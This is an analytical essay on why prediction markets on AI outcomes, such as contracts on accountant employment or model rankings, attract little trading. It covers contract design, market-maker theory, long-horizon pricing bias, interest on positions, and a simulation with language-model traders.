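On Arena, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time when the two are compared, whether their ratings are 1,500 and 1,400 or 1,600 and 1,500. If Arena added 50 points to every model's rating, the predicted votes would stay the same, but a contract on a model reaching 1,550 might pay out. A contract on a model's lead over a named older model would avoid this problem.

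### From one threshold to a distribution

A single threshold gives one probability, and the agency may want to know how bad things could get. An exchange can list several contracts on the same figure, each with a different threshold. If traders put the chance of fewer than 1.4 million accountants at 20% and of fewer than 1.5 million at 55%, the chance of a number in between is 55% − 20% = 35%. With two more thresholds, the ladder might look like this:

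| Contract pays if employment is | Price | Range | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.3 million | 5¢ | Below 1.3 million | 5% |
| Below 1.4 million | 20¢ | 1.3 to 1.4 million | 15% |
| Below 1.5 million | 55¢ | 1.4 to 1.5 million | 35% |
| Below 1.6 million | 85¢ | 1.5 to 1.6 million | 30% |
| | | 1.6 million or more | 15% |

The median forecast is a little under 1.49 million, if the probability within each range is spread evenly. The lowest threshold also gives people who expect an upheaval a contract to buy.

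Traders have an incentive to keep the ladder consistent. If "below 1.5 million" fell to 18 cents while "below 1.4 million" stayed at 20, a trader could buy "yes" on the first for 18 cents and "no" on the second for 80. At least one of these contracts must pay $1, and both do if the figure lands between the two thresholds, so the trader spends 98 cents and gets back at least $1.

However, spreads make the implied probabilities less precise. If buyers bid 18 cents and sellers ask 22 on one contract, and they bid 53 and ask 57 on the other, the chance of an outcome between the two thresholds could be anywhere from 31% to 39%. A ladder also divides a small number of traders among more contracts. Metaculus avoids this by asking each forecaster for a whole distribution, as in its question *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*, which has 57 forecasters.

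### Why nobody can settle "AI caused it"

If the number of accountants fell to 1.35 million, the exchange would need to know how many there would have been without AI to decide whether AI caused the fall, and no statistic records that. Kalshi's contract on the leading reason for layoffs avoided this problem only by accepting the reasons employers gave.

Conditional contracts come closer. In these, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money unless a stated condition holds. One contract could pay if there are fewer than 1.4 million accountants in May 2028, with trades standing only if some AI system reaches 90% on an agreed benchmark by the end of 2027. A second would pay on the same outcome, but only if no system gets there. Suppose the first trades at 35 cents and the second at 15. Traders then think a fall below 1.4 million is 20 points more likely in a world where AI reaches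 the benchmark. If the chance of reaching it is 25%, these prices agree with the ordinary contract:

0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%.

It is tempting to read the 20 points as the effect of AI, but worlds with rapid AI progress may differ from the others in many ways. Suppose AI has no effect on accountants at all, and a boom and a slump are equally likely. In a boom, investors pay for more AI research and firms keep their accountants. In a slump, they do neither:

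| | Chance AI reaches the benchmark | Chance of fewer than 1.4 million accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 40% | 10% |
| Slump | 10% | 30% |

Most of the scenarios in which AI reaches the benchmark are economic booms, so the first contract should trade at 14 cents and the second at 22. AI would appear to protect accountants' jobs, although the example assumes it has no effect on them. Traders who understood this would still set those prices, because the contracts pay out on the outcome regardless of its cause.

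Adding conditions to a question can help separate the effects of AI from other influences. Metaculus asks for forecasts of employment if AI benchmarks stagnate and, separately, if the economy grows. The growth condition removes some of the influence of recessions, but not of regulation, interest rates or anything else that moves with AI progress. Only a condition set by lottery would remove all these influences. A government could choose by lottery which towns get a retraining programme, but nobody can assign AI progress that way.

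Conditional contracts are also hard to trade. If the condition has a 25% chance of being met, there is a 75% chance that traders just get their money back after having it tied up. Asterisk notes that few people use conditional questions even on Metaculus, where no money is at stake. For most purposes, including a student's choice of career, the unconditional contract on accountants is good enough.

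### What bad rules cost

Hall, in Free Systems, describes a Polymarket contract on a US government shutdown that settled according to when the Office of Personnel Management updated its website, rather than when the president signed the bill to end the shutdown. Traders who had correctly predicted the politics lost their bets because the website was updated late. The rule was clear, but it didn't match the question people thought they were betting on. Using a three-year average to settle a question about sudden job losses carries the same risk. Traders have also argued over whether the rapper Cardi B danced at the Super Bowl half-time show, because it was unclear what counted as dancing. "Achieves AGI" and "replaces accountants" would be much harder to define.

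Unclear rules damage the forecast even when the exchange eventually makes the right decision. Take a trader who thinks an event has a 70% chance and also sees a one-in-ten chance that the exchange will get the settlement wrong. To that trader the contract is worth

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66 cents.

At a price of 62 cents, the expected profit per contract drops from 8 cents to 4, before trading costs. Fewer people will trade, and the prices they set will be too close to 50%.

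Hall's remedy is for exchanges to share definitions, as banks did for credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults. Although the banks competed fiercely, they agreed through an industry body, ISDA, on standard terms and a common process for deciding when a default had happened. Prediction markets are far from this. Of 131 settled US election contests that Hall and Paschal examined, only 70 appeared on both Kalshi and Polymarket, as did 18% of 1,826 active ones. When prices on the two exchanges differ, a trader often can't tell whether one is wrong or the rules are different. If the rules were identical, the trader could buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the other, which would bring the prices together and let two thin markets work more like one.

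If exchanges shared rules, a drafting mistake would affect all of them at once. An exchange may also prefer contracts its competitors don't have. Labour contracts are probably the easiest place to start, because the Bureau's occupation codes already provide a common definition of an accountant. For the "best AI" contracts, the exchanges would first have to agree whether to rank companies, as Polymarket does, or models, as Kalshi does.

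## Who trades in prediction markets, and why few trade on AI

Even a contract with good rules needs people who want to trade it. In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish explain why such people are scarce. They divide the traders in any market into savers, who want their money to grow; gamblers, who want excitement; and "sharps", informed traders who expect to profit from superior analysis. Sharps go where savers or gamblers have already brought money.

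Prediction markets offer savers little. Shareholders as a group can expect to gain because companies use their capital to produce things, whereas a prediction market only moves money from losers to winners, and the exchange takes a fee. Someone who bought both the software-developer contract and its opposite would pay $1 and get back $1, minus fees.

Gamblers mostly want a quick result. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found that gamblers had bet only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match already under way at the Napoli Cup, a minor tournament. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the trading took place in the week before the vote.

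Informed traders care about the size of the market. A 1% advantage in a market of $1 billion is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% advantage in a market of $50 million. Without savers or gamblers, most prediction markets stay too small to pay a good analyst's salary. Whitaker and Mazlish therefore expected no dramatic growth, even if every legal barrier disappeared. At the time, only ten contracts on Kalshi had more than $100,000 in volume.

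### What the boom changed

That forecast failed within two years. Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket was under $5 billion in September 2025. By April 2026 it was about $24 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. It reached $53 billion in July, the month of the World Cup final, according to Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) gives a still higher figure for October, using data from the venture capital firm a16z crypto.

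These totals exaggerate the money involved, because they count every contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever the trader paid for it. In cash, traders spent $22.7 billion in October, or about 18 cents per contract. Much of the difference comes from parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that on one Saturday in September, long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's $3 billion in volume on stakes of just $4.1 million. That is less than half a cent per contract. Still, trading has boomed in cash terms too, with more spent in October alone than the $20.9 billion spent in all of 2025.

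Most trading in prediction markets is on sport. Between July 2024 and April 2026, sport made up 80% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's, with politics and cryptocurrency accounting for most of the rest. Bain reported in *BMW Championship, US Open Drove Huge Week For Sports* that sport made up about 76.5% of all prediction market volume in one week of August 2026. *how ai will save prediction markets* cites 2025 data in which science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up about 1.2% of volume.

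Whitaker and Mazlish were wrong about growth, but much of their reasoning holds. They thought gamblers would stay away because the questions were obscure and slow to resolve. The exchanges found they could keep listing popular questions that resolved quickly, and gamblers came. The law also mattered more than they suggested. Kalshi could not offer contracts on control of Congress until it won a court case in late 2024, and it introduced sports contracts only after that year's election.

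They also underestimated the appetite for questions outside sport. a16z crypto's *Charts* puts weekly trading on such questions at about $200 million in July 2025 and $3.6 billion in mid-2026. Not all gamblers insist on a quick result, and a famous enough question can attract traders years ahead. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 the 2028 presidential race had drawn $3.1 billion, more than the $2.7 billion for all of the 2026 midterm elections, although some of the $3.1 billion is probably very cheap contracts on unlikely candidates, each counted at $1.

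Few of the new customers seem likely to trade in a market on accountants. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed nearly 12,000 accounts that had traded on popular events. Over six weeks, the median account placed 46 trades, about three-quarters of them on a single topic, and the typical trade was worth $6.50. Much of the money left when the World Cup ended. According to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July*, the value of outstanding contracts fell from around $2 billion at the start of July to $1.2 billion at the end.

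### Why informed traders need someone to trade against

A market without gamblers is small and has another problem, which more money from informed traders would not solve. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1985 model of a market maker, a person or firm ready to both buy and sell.

Suppose a contract is on an event that has a 50% chance of happening, based on public information. Traders arrive one at a time. A share *a* of them know the outcome, so they buy if the event will happen and sell if it won't. The rest buy or sell with equal probability. The market maker can't tell who is informed, and competition from other market makers pushes its expected profit to zero.

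If the event is going to happen, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, so the chance that the next trader is a buyer is

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2.

If the event is not going to happen, only uninformed traders buy, and the chance is (1 − a)/2. Since both outcomes were equally likely to begin with, the probability of the event once somebody has bought is

[(1 + a)/2] / [(1 + a)/2 + (1 − a)/2] = (1 + a)/2.

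This is the lowest price at which the market maker can sell without expecting a loss. The same reasoning for a seller gives a break-even bid of (1 − a)/2, so the spread is exactly *a*:

| Informed share | Bid | Ask | Spread | Informed trader's gain per contract | Uninformed trader's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45¢ | 55¢ | 10¢ | 45¢ | 5¢ |
| 80% | 10¢ | 90¢ | 80¢ | 10¢ | 40¢ |
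| 100% | 0¢ | $1 | $1 | 0¢ | None left |

Suppose that 1,000 traders arrive at the opening prices, 10% of them are informed, and the event happens. The market maker sells to 550 traders at 55 cents and loses 45 cents on each contract. It buys from the other 450 at 45 cents and gains 55 cents on each. Its losses and gains are both $247.50, so it breaks even. Overall, the 100 informed traders make $45 at the expense of the 900 uninformed traders.

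In practice the market maker would change its prices after every order. After one purchase it would put the probability at 55%, then offer to buy at 50 cents and sell at about 60 cents. These changes are how informed trading moves the price toward the truth. Informed trading also makes market makers wary of adverse selection, in which the people most eager to trade with them are those who know more.

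When 80% of traders are informed, the uninformed traders lose an average of 40 cents per contract. In the model they keep trading anyway, but in a real market many would leave. Each departure would raise the share of informed traders, widen the spread and drive out more uninformed traders.

Gamblers sometimes tolerate bad prices, at least when the spread is modest. Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, note that Betfair offers good prices but remains a relatively small part of online betting in Britain. Informed traders can also make a market more attractive to gamblers because, as *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* points out, their presence reassures casual bettors that the odds are roughly fair.

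Early evidence suggests that professionals' profits come from amateurs' losses. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports that New York City Council investigators found "highly disproportionate net losses" in individual accounts compared with institutional ones. These findings are preliminary and come from an inquiry into marketing.

### When nobody trades

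The same thing happens when no trader knows the outcome, as in a market on how many accountants there will be in 2028. Suppose each informed trader has done research that points the right way 70% of the time. The break-even ask is then 50 + 20*a* cents, where *a* is the share of traders who are informed. That is 52 cents if 10% of traders are informed and 66 cents if 80% are. If all of them are, the ask is 70 cents, which is exactly what a buyer with favourable research thinks the contract is worth, so the buyer has nothing to gain by trading.

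Milgrom and Nancy Stokey generalized this point in their 1982 no-trade theorem. Rational traders will not trade on private information alone if they start with the same beliefs, have no other reason to trade, and all know this about one another. If one of them offers 60 cents for a contract that seemed worth 50, the others infer that the buyer has good news and refuse to sell.

Whitaker and Mazlish treat this as an unrealistic extreme that a market approaches as savers and gamblers leave. It may be even less realistic for AI. The theorem assumes that people with the same information would agree, but the survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that experts disagree mainly about how the economy would respond to highly capable AI. An economist who thinks AI researchers are bad at economics may take their eagerness to buy as a sign of error and sell to them. In the two-person market described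 earlier, the traders likewise keep their beliefs of 80% and 40% after seeing each other's offers.

Disagreement could therefore support some trading on AI even without gamblers, but probably not much. Both sides would have to be confident enough to bet real money and wait for the result, and a trader who is only fairly sure has good reason to wonder what the other side knows.

### Who could take the other side

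Gamblers already trade on the monthly race between AI companies, which has rivals, fans and a quick result. A market on the official number of accountants would appeal to them much less. That leaves hedgers, who trade to offset a loss they would suffer elsewhere. Like someone buying fire insurance, a hedger will accept a small expected loss in return for protection, and that loss can pay market makers and informed traders.

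Hall, in Free Systems, gives the example of a New York business owner worried that Mayor Zohran Mamdani will raise corporate taxes. The owner could hedge by buying contracts that pay out if the increase passes, and would need no skill at forecasting to do so. Hall adds that political markets currently have almost no hedgers. Empiricrafting similarly says that firms have not yet created enough demand for hedges against AI's effects on the labour market.

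A contract on employment in a whole occupation would protect workers poorly, though they seem the obvious candidates to buy one. Suppose an accountant buys 10,000 contracts on the number of accountants falling below 1.4 million, paying 22 cents each when the true probability is 20%. The accountant spends $2,200 for a possible $10,000, at an expected cost of $200. If the number of accountants then falls from 1.45 million to 1.35 million, the contracts pay, but about 93% of the jobs still exist, so most accountants who collected the money would not have needed it. An accountant who lost a job while total employment held at 1.41 million would get nothing.

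Insurers are a better fit for these contracts. A company that insured individual accountants against losing their jobs could use the contracts to hedge, since its claims would depend largely on the total number of accountants who lost their jobs. A business that sells exam courses to accountants is also exposed to that total.

All these hedgers would want to buy contracts that pay out when jobs disappear, so somebody has to sell them. AI companies are natural sellers. A company whose software replaces accountants does well if the number of accountants falls and badly if it doesn't. By selling the contract, it would earn money when its product disappointed and pay out when it could best afford to. But other traders might be reluctant to deal with the company because it would know more than they did about its own software.

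### Do yes-or-no contracts make good hedges?

A commenter on Hall's essay argued that nobody will use prediction markets to hedge, because most losses vary in size while the contracts pay all or nothing. For example, a course provider might lose $1 million in revenue for every 50,000 by which the number of accountants falls below 1.45 million. It could buy a million contracts that pay if the number falls below 1.4 million. Or it could buy a million at each of five thresholds (1.4, 1.35, 1.3, 1.25 and 1.2 million), so that the payout rises as the number falls.

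| Accountants | Lost revenue | Payment from one threshold | Payment from five thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,401,000 | $0.98 million | $0 | $0 |
| 1,399,000 | $1.02 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1,299,000 | $3.02 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 1,199,000 | $5.02 million | $1 million | $5 million |

With one threshold, a difference of 2,000 accountants decides whether the provider gets $1 million or nothing, and a collapse in employment leaves it mostly unprotected. With five thresholds, the payments follow the loss much more closely, and smaller steps would do better still. An exchange could also list a contract whose payment rises steadily as the count falls. The objection therefore holds for a single yes-or-no contract, but exchanges could fix the problem. However, the provider needs to buy millions of contracts in five liquid markets, and no such market exists at present.

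Some risks are yes-or-no events. *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (Gouker, 2026) reproduces an advertisement about a property manager in the ski town of Big Sky, who bought contracts that pay if the resort does not open before 22 November. Kalshi has also posted documentation for "on-request" markets, in which a customer asks market makers to quote a price on the weather at a particular place or the cancellation of a concert (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights*). For accountants, a comparable risk might be a law that lets AI systems sign off audits. The ski advertisement shows that Kalshi wants hedgers, but it is weak evidence that many will trade.

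Whitaker and Mazlish argue more broadly that when many people want to hedge a risk, banks and exchanges have usually already built something better for it than a prediction market. Kalshi's most popular contracts in 2024 were on interest rates, which professionals could already trade as futures. Most investors also care less about whether a particular law passes than about share prices, which they can hedge directly.

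Someone worried about AI can also buy shares in AI and chip companies. Unlike a prediction market contract, these can be expected to grow in value over time, and they might do especially well if AI replaced many workers. But if competition made AI very cheap, accountants could lose their jobs while AI companies made little profit. Asterisk similarly argues that oil futures are too blunt to isolate a particular risk from the war in Iran. Shares are probably still the better hedge for most workers, but they are of little use to a course provider exposed to one occupation, or to anyone who wants to know what will happen to that occupation.

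*Two Concepts of Markets* describes an argument by Agustin Lebron, a former trader at the firm Jane Street, that market makers need to hedge too. A market maker who sells a bet on rising oil prices can buy oil futures, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. Market makers have nothing comparable to buy when they sell a bet on an election, so they mostly stay away from such bets.

This can't be the whole explanation, because nobody can buy part of a football result either, and football markets are busy. A market maker in sport can spread its risk over thousands of unrelated matches. That would be harder with AI contracts, since a single breakthrough could move the prices of contracts on accountants, software developers and bookkeepers together.

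### Who may trade, and what the exchanges list

Legal restrictions are probably only a small part of the reason so few people trade on AI. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, oversees Kalshi. Kalshi accepts customers aged 18 and over and operates in states where sports betting is illegal, including California and Texas, according to NPR's *Kalshi says it's not a sportsbook even as World Cup bets surge* (2026).

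Polymarket's main exchange is offshore, and the CFTC does not regulate it. Americans can reach it by using a VPN to hide their location, and they accounted for about 30% of its volume in the year to April 2026. The CFTC has reportedly reopened an investigation into their access (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*). Polymarket also has a regulated US exchange, but it handled only $1.3 billion in volume in April, compared with $9 billion offshore.

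More than a dozen state regulators accuse the two companies of running unlicensed gambling, mainly because of their sports contracts. A Nevada court banned Kalshi's sports contracts, though Utah moved in November to drop criminal charges against the company. If the states win, contracts on AI may well remain legal, but the exchanges would lose much of the revenue that could subsidise those contracts. Legal permission alone seems to achieve little. Betting on elections and other events has long been legal in Britain, yet in 2024 Betfair rarely offered markets on economics or science.

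The exchanges' incentives are a bigger obstacle. They earn fees when people trade, so they earn the most from questions that settle quickly and free the money for another bet. A customer with $1,000 can stake it 52 times a year on weekly contracts, but only once on a contract held for five years. In October 2026, outstanding contracts were worth $3.1 billion. Traders spent about seven times that amount during the month, and the industry collected $647 million in fees.

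Kalshi and Polymarket depend on trading fees, so a weekly "best AI" contract suits them much better than a five-year contract on accountants, which takes at least as much work to write and settle. Asterisk concludes that the two companies host their AI markets to serve bettors rather than to produce useful information.

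## Why distant outcomes attract little money

Traders who stake money on a five-year contract also give up the return that money could have earned elsewhere. This opportunity cost is negligible over a week, but over five years it can exceed the profit from betting against a badly wrong price.

Take a contract that settles in five years and pays $1 if there are then fewer than 1.4 million accountants. A trader thinks the chance is 20%, cares only about expected profit, and could earn 4% a year on government bonds. A dollar in bonds would grow to 1.04⁵ = $1.217. The contract's expected payout is 20 cents, so buying it at price p beats bonds only if

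0.20 > 1.217p, which means p is below 16.4 cents.

To bet against the event, the trader buys the opposite contract for 1 − p. Its expected payout is 80 cents, so this beats bonds only if

0.80 > 1.217(1 − p), which means p is above 34.2 cents.

At any price in between, the trader is better off staying out. A price of 30 cents could therefore persist even if every trader thought it was ten cents too high. Betting against the outcome costs 70 cents and returns an expected 80 cents in five years, a gain of 14%, while bonds would gain 22%.

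The no-trade range depends on the horizon and on what the money could earn elsewhere. For a trader who believes 20%, it looks like this:

| Return elsewhere | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 19–23¢ | 18–26¢ | 16–34¢ |
| 10% a year | 18–27¢ | 17–34¢ | 12–50¢ |

The second row is roughly right for someone who would otherwise hold shares.

Disagreement can still produce trades if it is large enough. A buyer and a seller together put up $1, which would have grown to $1.217 in bonds. If the buyer believes the probability is q₁ and the seller believes it is q₂, the payouts they expect add up to 1 + q₁ − q₂. Both can expect to beat bonds only if their beliefs differ by more than 21.7 percentage points. If one person thinks the chance is 30% and another thinks it is 10%, there is no price at which both would trade. This is a serious obstacle for contracts on 2030, because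 the typical forecasts for that year in the survey by Karger and colleagues agreed closely.

These sums assume that traders hold their contracts until they resolve. A trader who sold at 30 cents could take a profit early if the price fell to 20 within six months. But other traders would have to push the price down, and they face the same cost of waiting. Counting on them would be risky in a thin market.

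### Why distant prices drift toward 50%

The five-year range extends less than 4 cents below the trader's belief of 20% but more than 14 cents above it, because at a price of 20 cents, a bet on the event ties up 20 cents while a bet against it ties up 80. Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) showed that this difference in money at risk biases the price as well as reducing liquidity.

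Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reached a similar result by adding time to Manski's model. If a dollar would grow to β elsewhere, the people who stay out at price p are those whose beliefs lie between

1 − (1 − p)β and pβ.

At a price of 20 cents, with β at 1.217, people who put the chance between 2.7% and 24.3% don't trade. Someone who thinks the chance is 28% will buy, but someone who thinks it is 12% will not sell. More sellers than buyers stay out, so the price rises. When the event is likely, more buyers than sellers stay out, and the price falls.

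Suppose half the traders put the probability at 12% and the other half at 28%, for an average of 20%. The optimists will pay at most 23.0 cents, and the pessimists will sell for no less than 27.7 cents. If both groups posted their best offers, nobody would trade, and Polymarket would display the midpoint, 25%. An average belief of 80% would similarly appear as 75%.

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an exchange that has since closed, using more than 500,000 trades. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias toward 50 cents was stronger when more than 100 days remained, as the theory predicts.

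In the later half of the data, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it would have returned 9.55% on average. That gain disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year. A gambler who wants to bet the same money again next week may well be that impatient, high as the rate seems.

The theory doesn't explain every price. If savings accounts pay 5%, a trader interested only in profit should pay at most about 95 cents for a contract that could pay $1 in a year, but people on Intrade paid more. Page and Clemen suspect that some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

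More recent evidence comes from contracts whose outcome is hardly in doubt. For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. That price implied about a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that even someone certain of the outcome could reasonably refuse to pay more, because the profit at 96 cents is only 4.2% and the money is tied up for most of a year.

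One study looked at Polymarket contracts that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week, and used the highest prices for each length of time remaining to estimate the return traders demand for waiting. The average estimate was between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how "highest" was defined. Across 4,273 markets, near-certain contracts were more underpriced the longer they had to run. Allowing for the estimated return removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern.

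The range is wide, and the method probably exaggerates the underpricing. Gebele and Matthes left out markets whose price later reversed sharply, which removes many of the cases where 95 cents was too high. Correcting prices for the cost of waiting also did little for overall accuracy. With more than 180 days to go, the Brier score improved only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Most of the error in long-range forecasts comes from uncertainty about what will happen, which adjusting for interest cannot reduce.

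### Interest on open positions

The obvious remedy is to pay traders while they wait. Kalshi announced in October 2024, in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, that customers would earn 4.05% a year on cash and open positions. In December 2026 it was paying 3.50%, to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket introduced a 4% "holding reward" in September 2025, and its *Positions & Tokens* still listed that rate in May 2026. The reward covers only selected markets. The 13 eligible events Polymarket listed in March 2026 were about elections, national leaders and the war in Ukraine, and none was about AI.

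The interest Kalshi pays nearly solves the problem for a trader who could otherwise earn 4% from a bond. If the interest is treated as a return on the original stake, and the trader gives an outcome five years away a 20% chance, the range of prices at which neither side is worth buying shrinks from 16–34 cents to about 20–22 cents. For a trader with the same belief who expects 10% from shares, it shrinks only from 12–50 cents to about 15–41 cents.

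The interest is also less secure than a bond's. Both exchanges can change their rates at any time, and both pay on a position's current value. If a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25, interest accrues on $250 instead of $500. Kalshi values positions at the last traded price, which may be long out of date in a market where few people trade.

Intrade gives another reason for doubt, because it paid interest on balances above $20,000 and its distant prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that the best traders had better uses for their money. Someone who expects to make 2% on each trade can expect to earn more than 10% from five trades in a row, but not with money locked in a long contract. A market on accountants would most need informed traders like these.

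Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio suited to each person's risk tolerance. That would help people who want the return on shares, but the exchange would have to decide who bears the loss if the shares fall before it has to pay the winners their dollar.

Exchanges can also tie up less of traders' money. Polymarket lets a trader who holds both a contract and its opposite redeem the pair for $1 at any time. In some markets with several possible outcomes, it also lets traders combine bets against different outcomes. Suppose the number of accountants must fall in one of five ranges, and a trader bets against four of them. At least three of those bets are certain to win, so the exchange can return $3 right away and leave the trader with one contract on the fifth range. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in such markets trade closer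 to $1, and that the effect is larger when there are more outcomes. For a set of contracts on employment, returning money early may help as much as paying interest.

Gebele and Matthes also found near-certain prices closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as one would expect if paying interest raises these prices, but the two exchanges differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. Polymarket's selective reward could even make the problem worse for contracts that don't earn it. A trader can hold both sides of a rewarded contract and collect 4% with no risk from the outcome, and so might demand more than 4% to hold a contract that earns no reward. They have not yet seen this effect clearly in the data.

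### Maresca's simulated markets

Paying interest on positions is too new to test well on real long-term contracts, so Maresca (2026) simulated such markets in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Each market had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2, and each trader started with $10,000. Half were instructed to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. The traders didn't know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Each privately saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability.

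The traders then had ten rounds to post, change and cancel orders. Afterwards they divided their remaining cash between a safe asset paying 4% a year and a risky one with an expected return of 10%. The event settled after either four days or two years, and positions either earned the safe rate or earned nothing. Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination:

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
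|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Final spread | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 1.1¢ | 2.3¢ |
| Total volume | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |

The longer horizon added 0.72 percentage points to the error without interest but only 0.12 with it, so interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Interest had a much larger practical effect on participation, raising the share of wealth in two-year markets from 17% to 62%, but spreads remained wide.

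The 83% figure is imprecise, since the reported p-value implies that interest reduced the error by between about 0.1 and 1.1 points. When Maresca averaged the error over all ten rounds instead of using the final price, the benefit of interest was too small to distinguish from chance. The rise in participation, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the long-horizon problem. A version of Antweiler's model adapted to the experiment predicted a bias of about 6 points, and Page and Clemen had also found much larger errors than the experiment did. One explanation Maresca offers is that people know less about distant events, whereas the simulated traders had equally good information at both horizons. But ignorance alone shouldn't produce the bias that Page and Clemen found. If traders who know little price events at 40 cents, those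 events should still happen about 40% of the time.

It seems more likely that the simulated traders didn't weigh the cost of waiting as strictly as the theory assumes. After 200 draws, their estimates would typically be within two points of the truth. The safe asset earned 8% over two years, so by the earlier calculation two traders would have to disagree by more than 8 points for both to gain. Hardly any would have disagreed by that much, yet the traders still put 17% of their wealth into the market. They may have traded partly because the instructions presented the exercise as a trading experiment. Maresca argues that language models tend to be more rational than people in economic experiments, which should have made the effect of the horizon larger.

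The simulation is good evidence about the direction of the effect, because only the horizon and the interest differed between the markets. It is much weaker evidence about how many people would trade a real contract on accountants. Every simulated trader was already in the market, received good information for free and had no other contracts to trade. Maresca had also dropped traders with a low tolerance for risk after they rarely took part in trial runs. Paying interest can lead people in a market to commit more money, but it doesn't give them a reason to spend a month researching accountants.

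### When the event changes what money is worth

A further problem with contracts on transformative or catastrophic AI is that the event could change the value of the winnings. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, an online post sympathetic to subsidising markets on AI, leaves open how such markets would work if traders expected extinction, the seizure of their assets or extreme interest rates.

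Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will make most goods very cheap and most people rich by a certain date. An extra dollar would then be worth only half as much to the trader as it would otherwise. Ignoring the cost of waiting, buying at price p breaks even when the value of the expected gain equals that of the expected loss:

0.30 × 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.70 × p.

The solution is 0.15/0.85, or about 18 cents. The trader would sell at any higher price, despite believing that the chance is 30%. The cost of waiting creates a range in which nobody trades, whereas this effect moves the price itself. The result depends heavily on what money is worth if the event happens:

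| Value of a dollar if the event happens | Most the trader would pay, believing 30% |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 46¢ |
| The same | 30¢ |
| Half | 18¢ |
| A tenth | 4¢ |
| Nothing | 0¢ |

A reader can't infer the probability traders assign to an event from a price of 18 cents without knowing how much a dollar would be worth to them if the event happened. The price could mean they believe the probability is 18% if money would keep its value, or 68% if a dollar would be worth a tenth as much. A contract that pays out if humans go extinct should have a price of zero whatever traders believe, because no winner could collect.

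The bias can also go the other way, as when a software developer buys a contract to hedge against losing work. If AI made shareholders rich and workers poor, the two groups would bid different amounts for the same contract even if they agreed on the probability.

People who expect transformative AI may also have a better bet available. Suppose money keeps its value, and the trader expects AI shares to triple if the event happens and stay flat if it doesn't. At a 30% chance, a dollar in those shares has an expected value of

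0.30 × $3 + 0.70 × $1 = $1.60.

The trader would then buy the contract only below 0.30/1.60, or 19 cents, and sell it only above 56 cents. People with the strongest views on AI may therefore stay out of the market and hold shares instead. Making the contract pay out in shares wouldn't be a clean fix, because the winnings would be worth three times as much if the event happened, and the trader would pay up to 56 cents for a 30% chance.

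Interest rates can also indicate what investors expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years, or dead, has less reason to save. If enough investors thought that way, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise faster than expected inflation. An investor who predicted this could profit as soon as others began to agree, before a boom or catastrophe made money less useful. But a rise in rates wouldn't show which of the two investors expected, and government borrowing can raise rates too. Higher rates would also widen the no-trade range for every long-dated contract unless the exchanges raised their own rates to match.

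Traders in a prediction market can take their profit early by selling if the price moves their way. This works for a contract on an AI boom, because the final holder gets something of value. It fails for a contract on extinction, because no buyer has a reason to hold it at the end, so nobody should buy it earlier in the hope of reselling it.

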